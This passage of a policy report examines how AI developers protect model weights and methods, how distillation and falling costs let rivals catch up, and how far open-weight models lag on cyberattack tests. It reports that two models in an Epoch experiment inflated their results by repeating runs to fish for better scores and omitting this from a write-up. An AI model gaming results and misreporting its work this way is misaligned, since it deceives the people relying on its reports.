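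| | Unauthorised use | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the developer's computers | On the thief's computers |
| Can the developer see the requests? | Yes, if it keeps and checks logs | No |
| Can the thief retrain the model or strip out its safeguards? | No, beyond any customisation the service offers | Yes |
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, by cancelling the key | No |

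Anthropic could end the Mythos incident in an hour and a half because it still held the only copies of the model. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA. But two weeks of access is long enough to do harm with a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a user whose key is cancelled still has the answers. A patient user could also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, which is covered in the section on how soon others catch up.

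Anthropic's monitoring did not discover the contractors, which suggests that restricted release may fail more often than the public knows. Each new partner brings its own staff and suppliers. The Mythos case involved at least three organisations besides Anthropic, counting Mercor and LiteLLM, the open-source tool through which hackers had entered Mercor.

### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

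RAND's experts disagreed most about whether weights can be kept from thieves. Some believed the measures in SL3 would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states. Others said no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Optimists can point out that companies could do much more to protect weights. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that the problem is solvable with heavy investment and a partnership between companies and government, though SL5 might take five years of research and development. Weights are also unusually well suited to protection because they form a very large file that few people need to copy, and a developer can design hardware around it.

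AI can help find security weaknesses. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, citing a November 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is encouraging that Anthropic found the flaws, but worrying that a company that takes security seriously had so many. Amodei thought the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

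Past attacks support the pessimists. RAND lists successful attacks on US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, and several of these targets had invested heavily in security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* adds recent Chinese operations against Microsoft and the US State Department. Intelligence agencies can also keep much of their most sensitive material off the internet, whereas an AI company needs to sell access to its best models.

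RAND defines SL5, the highest level on its scale, as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Even that may not be enough, because a state needs only one operation to succeed. The realistic aim is to make theft slow, expensive and likely to be noticed. That could protect a model for the months in which it is ahead of its rivals, but is much less likely to keep it secret for decades.

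Stronger security also slows research. Some of RAND's experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces would reduce the problem by letting researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it. Rosen says that companies would also have to isolate their systems from outside networks and control their suppliers more strictly. Every experiment that needs an outside tool or an extra approval then takes longer.

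Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how much work it takes to protect weights. It describes a company-wide effort that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

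In November Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to protect the weights better. It also moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart and their models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay would shorten that lead by roughly 12 to 23%. Theft of the newest model could erase most of the lead at once, so the delay is worthwhile for the United States if it makes theft much less likely.

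A single company has less reason to accept the delay, because it bears the whole burden and may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, therefore told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise, which companies cannot buy elsewhere.

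## Can ideas and code be kept secret?

Someone who learns how a developer made a model can use the method in every model they train afterwards, if they have the computing power, data and engineers, whereas stealing the weights gets them only one finished model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND left these methods aside as harder to protect. Two years later, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), it applied the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind a model.

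### Why an idea is harder to hold than a file

Some algorithmic insights, such as a company's complete system for training a model, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences and can be just as valuable. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

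The limits on outgoing data described in the previous section do not prevent a leak of this kind. A connection so slow that it takes three months to send a terabyte of weights could send a page of notes, about 24,000 bits, in a fortieth of a second. An employee can also remember the contents and leak them without using the connection.

An insight such as a training recipe may be in the code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so a spy can go after whichever is least protected. Some ideas are visible from outside the company. Once a company sells a model that reasons through a problem before answering, competitors know the approach works. Stolen weights can also reveal part of the method, so a company that wants to protect its ideas has to protect its weights too.

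The harm a leak does depends on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen this technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have greatly improved every language model it trained from then on. A criminal with no large computers would have gained much less. But techniques for improving a finished model take little computing power to apply, so a small group could use them to get more out of a model it had downloaded for free. For a developer worried about misuse rather than competition, these techniques may be the more dangerous ones to lose.

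### Forty-four routes

The 2026 study lists 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission. It takes 38 of them from the earlier work on weights and adds six that matter because people can see, hear and repeat ideas:

- learning them from former employees
- drawing them out of current staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
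- planting data that later makes a model give secrets away

In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists which classes of attacker could use each route. The specialists rated several routes as feasible for every class, from the most capable states down to an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricking staff, former employees, and tampering with the open-source software that AI developers build on. Amateurs can use these routes because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. About 5.5 of every 1,000 code updates on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contain an unprotected password or key.

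The specialists worried most about people. A researcher may give away something important in a conference talk without noticing, and no software can prevent that. Researchers are used to discussing their work, so a spy who asks technical questions looks like any other interested colleague. The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of real thefts. Three of the specialists were experts in human spying and only one was an AI researcher, but the routes they rated highest are familiar from other industries.

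AI tools have made ideas and code harder to keep secret. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show an employee something the company meant to keep from them.

### What protection would require

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to defend against the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes those below it and assumes the weights are suitably protected.

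| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important computers for intrusions, private copies of AI tools for internal tests | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices and messages, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own codewords and confidentiality agreements, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
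| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, rooms shielded against eavesdropping, two-person access, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the organisation operates |
| ISL5 | Isolated sites, government-style vetting, no one working in two of the top compartments, no remote work | Severe |

The scheme is based mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing the company's knowledge so that each employee learns only one part and no one can take all of it. At ISL2, this is little more than a habit of not sharing information widely. At ISL4, the computers enforce the divisions, so a spy who got hired would reach the secrets of only one compartment.

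Dividing knowledge into separate compartments is awkward for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. An engineer trying to find out why a training run is failing may need to know about the data, the model's design and the training method. If these are in separate compartments, the engineer has to ask for permission or work without some of that information.

At the top two levels, ISL4 and ISL5, a laboratory would start to resemble a secret weapons programme. Staff at ISL4 would have to report relationships, clear their publications with the company and pass a check when leaving secure areas. They would also have to take holidays, partly so that colleagues might notice irregularities while they were away. The company might plant false information to trace leaks. ISL5 would add living quarters on site, and the rules would still apply even if a critical system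 were down. Building the sites and vetting the staff could take years and would probably need government help.

The specialists largely agreed about the lower levels and about how much the higher ones would cost, but they disagreed about whether the higher ones were worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as shielded rooms were essential against states, while some cybersecurity experts doubted that these measures were necessary or good value.

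Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level, but they note that a company could reasonably choose a higher one for weights than for ideas, such as level 4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. A company that wants to keep its researchers productive may well prefer this. But ISL2 is not designed to stop disgruntled employees, criminal syndicates or states, so the company would have to accept that a serious rival could learn its methods.

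### Anthropic's source code leak

Code is easier to guard than an idea because it is a file, but it can still get out through a mistake in routine work. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool. Companies normally scramble a product's code before distributing it. According to *Inside Claude Code*, this update accidentally included a file for translating the scrambled code back to the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, found the file and posted a link to it.

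The file exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) gives its size as 59.8 megabytes, which would take about eight minutes to transfer even at 1 megabit a second. Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak exposed Claude Code's harness but not the model's weights. The harness is the program around the model that gives it instructions for using other software and limits what it does. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product. A security researcher whom Nolan interviewed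 also thought it might help skilled attackers look for ways around Anthropic's safeguards.

The leak probably hurt Anthropic's business more than it hurt safety, since a harness does little without a capable model. But it suggests that code is hard to keep secret. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Code in February 2025, and days before the second leak it had left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. None of these cases involved a spy. Each time a company updates a product that runs on customers' computers, it has to send them new files and could include the wrong one by mistake.

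### The argument for closed research

Some people in AI safety think a project must be good at keeping secrets before it has anything dangerous to hide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made "research closure" one of the requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.

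The reasoning is close to Bostrom's about a tight race, in which a careful team needs time to make its system safe and loses that time if a less careful team gets the method. Everyone who knows the method must hold back, because one exception is enough for disaster. A project that cannot keep its results secret therefore cannot use its lead. Nor can a project wait until the last moment to learn to keep secrets, because by then it will have hired people who expect to publish and to talk to friends at other laboratories.

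Yudkowsky did not think secrecy would hold for long. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

One objection is that a closed project controls only its own discoveries. If several laboratories are working on similar problems with similar tools, one of them will probably find the same method and may publish it. Another is that secrecy protects a careless project as well as a careful one. Outsiders cannot see whether the leader is using its lead to work on safety, and as Bostrom pointed out, developers easily fool themselves about safety when nobody else can check. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a project that is far ahead and also trustworthy, and he asked for trustworthy leadership as a separate requirement. The argument gives little support for secrecy at a company a few months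 ahead of its competitors.

MIRI applied the idea to its own work. In 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was studying how intelligent systems work in order to make them safe, and it feared that the same understanding could help others build them. Soares also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first worrying whether they were safe to share.

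Under the policy, nobody outside MIRI could tell whether its hidden results were dangerous or even useful, so donors and other researchers had to take its progress on trust. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. In 2020 MIRI said its main line of private research had largely failed. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it deprived MIRI of outside critics who might have spotted problems earlier and left other researchers little to learn from.

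### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, just after German chemists had split uranium. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a bomb might be possible if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. He asked colleagues in the United States and France to keep their measurements of these neutrons secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its results in March and April. That one refusal ended the attempt, and the Americans then published their own results.

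Secrecy worked better once the war had started. In 1940 Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from less pure graphite, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered, because at least one German physicist suspected impurities and cost also played a part. Still, Fermi's measurement was a much more specific secret than the one Szilard had tried to keep in 1939. Few people could do the measurement well, and it needed to stay secret for only a few years.

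The silence also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Bostrom later warned that people can draw this kind of inference when information is suppressed.

Even after the main ideas were known, building a nuclear bomb took a great deal of skill. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers to examine why in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. The designers relied on judgement they had learned from older colleagues over many years. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing weapons for a generation, much of this judgement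 would disappear, and a later programme would have to reinvent part of the technology.

The early bomb programmes suggest that building a nuclear weapon takes know-how as well as a design. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its own until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to help build the first bombs, yet it took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build its own, compared with about three years for the Manhattan Project. Both countries also had to build reactors and plants with fewer resources than the Americans had, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

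A clearer case came in the 2000s, when the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records and that almost all the experts had retired or left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong, partly because modern purification removed an impurity that the old process had relied on, though no one had realised it.

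AI development also depends on tacit knowledge. The students who copied GPT-2 could not find out how OpenAI had filtered the web pages it used for training, and Leahy's version suffered from his inexperience. Experienced engineers recognise problems in large training runs that newcomers miss.

But the comparison with software fails in several ways. A thief with a drawing of a bomb must still build it, but a stolen program runs as well for the thief as for its author, even if the thief does not understand it. Much of what the engineers learned is already in the code. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model within hours and correct their mistakes, while bomb designers had very few tests. Governments can control plutonium, but anyone can rent computing power, and the amount needed to reach a given ability falls every year. Finally, American weapons designers had only a couple of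 possible employers, both working for the same government, while AI engineers can take their skills to a competitor within days. The need for tacit knowledge may slow a newcomer with no experienced staff, but it is poor protection against a rich company that can hire experienced engineers.

### Will AI rediscover withheld methods?

Keeping methods secret would be much less useful if anyone could ask a model to rediscover them. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave a strong existing training method to two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands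 of dollars, and no internet access.

Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training down. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and the records show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Anyone who used these models to search for a rival's secret would have had to check every claimed discovery by hand.

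Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging its source, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too fell short. Knowing the idea was evidently not enough to make it work, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected.

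This evidence comes from one method and a handful of attempts, but other tests of open-ended research had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them poorly, and they stopped before spending half of their budget for using AI models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for better training methods without internet access. The winning combinations all used components similar to known ones.

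Models do better when a task has a clear score that they can improve step by step. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search needed only ten rounds to find a recipe that trained a small language model in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the standard starting point. The search also found a way to improve an already trained model, and this method scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a common technique. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable beat the best known solution in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Fable introduced new ideas, whereas older models had mostly adjusted existing settings.

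A secret that consists of many small efficiency gains is therefore probably less safe than one that depends on an unusual idea, but this difference may not last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Most of these tasks are far easier than inventing a method, but they include the coding and experiments on which the models in Epoch's test often failed. A rival laboratory would also have an easier problem than the one Epoch set, because its own researchers would choose the promising ideas and leave the routine work to agents.

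Publication now spreads an idea further than it used to. Astra could draw on SDPO because the paper was probably in its training data, so people using Astra could benefit from the method without reading about it. A laboratory that withholds a paper keeps the idea out of its competitors' models and away from their staff, at least until somebody else publishes the same idea.

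## How soon others reach the same capability

Even if a developer keeps its weights and methods completely secret, competitors may build another model with the same capability. They can train on the original model's answers, wait until training becomes cheaper, or develop the capability on their own. Once any of them publishes its model's weights, anyone can use the capability.

### Distillation

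Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It also works on a competitor's model, because the developer needs only an account, not the weights.

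A distillation project can be small. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to them because they could pay for an expensive answer once and use it repeatedly.

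Anthropic alleged much larger efforts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
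| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could be used as the reward in training another model. In others, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples for teaching a model to reason.

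Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a volume that would not look strange for one busy programmer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A competitor can therefore start copying a model almost as soon as its developer begins selling access.

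The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises their advisory. The agencies believe the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also dispute DeepSeek's widely reported training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

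China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. It described distillation as common practice among AI companies, including American ones, and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The technique is common, but the Americans object to the fake accounts, the breach of their terms of use and the scale.

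### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The agencies go further and call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development, as quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Neither source is neutral. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Its figures are also evidence of how much the companies copied, not of how much their models improved as a result.

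Distillation is probably only part of the explanation. Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Large models learn from trillions of tokens in their main training run, so billions of tokens copied from another model can improve particular skills but cannot replace that run. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says Z.ai, one of the six companies, has succeeded because it is very good at its job, having worked on the same line of models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

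A model that learned mostly from Claude's answers should be weak where Claude's filters block the answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this test to Kimi K3, which Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable. K3 does nearly as well as the best American models on general tests, but it scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 76% for the leading American models. That gap is consistent with training on filtered answers, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, which would help explain K3's general ability without any copying.

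If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters that stop customers from misusing a model also keep dangerous skills out of the answers that competitors collect. The American agencies suggest further measures, such as checking customers' identities more strictly, varying the answers, or quietly switching suspects to a weaker model. These measures could hurt customers whom a company wrongly suspects. The surest protection is not to sell access at all, because competitors can't collect answers from a model used only inside the company.

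Distillation also has a built-in limit. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company that only copies will stay behind the leader, but the size of the gap matters more to whether secrecy works.

### Falling cost

Competitors can also wait. Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper as methods and hardware improve. If the cost halves every *h* months, a training run that costs C₀ now will cost this much after *t* months:

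C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

RAND estimates that the cost of matching a given training run halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four. Clark roughly estimates that GPT-2 became 200 times cheaper to train in five years, which is a similar rate of one halving every 7.8 months.

The same formula shows how long a group with a smaller budget B has to wait:

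t = h × log₂(C₀/B)

A group with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months. A group with a hundredth of the budget waits about 53 months. Falling cost is therefore the main factor in when universities, small companies and eventually criminals can afford to train such a model. It explains much less about how large companies catch up within a few months, since under the formula the cost falls by only about 40% in six months.

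Some companies have done much better than the formula. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of overall ability. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train K2.5, about one-eleventh as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and distillation could account for some of the difference. Even so, a company that withholds an expensive model cannot assume that competitors will have to spend as much to match it.

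Falling training costs do not necessarily narrow the gap between the leader and its followers. The leader benefits from the same progress, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A method that lets a small company train last year's best model for half the price also lets the largest company train a better model for what it spent last year. The leader will usually encounter new dangerous capabilities first, and it can use that warning. But a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime, and each year more people can afford to train one.

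Running a model of a given capability also becomes easier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

### Independent development and open release

Some competitors develop a capability on their own and then publish the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI had held back GPT-2, a far weaker model, for about nine months.

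Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos Preview model since April because its abilities were similar to those of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It later tested both models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On this one test, the open-weight model had almost caught up with the restricted one in about four months.

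Filtering answers can prevent competitors from copying a dangerous skill, but not from developing it themselves. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected users and blocked advanced hacking requests on its public models, so Z.ai probably could not have copied much of its model's hacking skill from Claude. Z.ai may have got some answers past the filters, but it more likely trained the skill itself.

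No single company can close this route, because each developer decides for itself what to publish. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI had no say in that decision or in Z.ai's.

### Measured lags in overall ability

The lag is the time between when a closed model first has a capability and when an open-weight model does. Researchers usually estimate it by giving both kinds of model the same tests and comparing the release dates of models with similar scores.

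Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best scores of open-weight models over time with the best scores of all models. It found that open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to reach the same score, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. An open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 was briefly level with the best closed model in 2024.

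Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was generous, since it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

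A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was eight points on the index, and Epoch AI found that the leading models had been gaining 14 points a year. At that pace, a gain of eight points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also reported longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

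### Measured lags in cyberattack

The most detailed results on a single dangerous ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to work for experts with over ten years' experience. The second is a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. One such simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

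GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because the institute has fewer tests of that kind.

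The institute also found that the open-weight models were cheaper, at advertised prices, on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

A full attempt on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who waits for an open-weight model may therefore get similar ability at a lower price and can afford many more attempts.

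In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
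| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. K3's much lower reliability matters less if an attacker can keep trying. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

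GLM-5.3 replaced K3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking a few weeks later. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. CAISI's parent agency estimated a lag of only about four months, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

| Who measured it | When | Ability | Lag in months |
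|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The British institute found that the lag in cyberattack capability had shrunk. Epoch's overall figure grew slightly, but Epoch also changed its method. For 2026, four to eight months is a reasonable working range for the lag.

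### Why the real lag may be longer or shorter

These studies measure the lag from a closed model's release, but some capabilities exist well before that. Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, and it leaves out models without enough public test results. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is an actual lag of seven.

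Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. CAISI saw this with GLM-5.2. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse on the private test than the older Opus 4.6.

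Memorization can cause a similar problem. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model had used code memorized during training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it does not necessarily distort the comparison. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on common tests and that this somewhat reduced its general ability. He thinks open-weight models often seem strong but handle unfamiliar problems less well than closed ones.

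The real lag may also be shorter than measured. In 2025 Epoch had too few results to score several promising open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so it wrote that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was. The British institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Once a model's weights are public, thousands of people can fine-tune it and build better tools around it, so its ability may keep growing after the test.

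The gap may be even smaller for a criminal. The joint test compared Kimi K3 with American models, but the testers had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone without special access may therefore get more help with an attack from the best open-weight model than from a closed model that is months ahead.

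None of these lags is for models' ability to help with biological weapons, and the British institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Developers can train and test hacking skills automatically because an attack either works or fails. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, so competitors may take longer to catch up there.

### Combining theft and catching up

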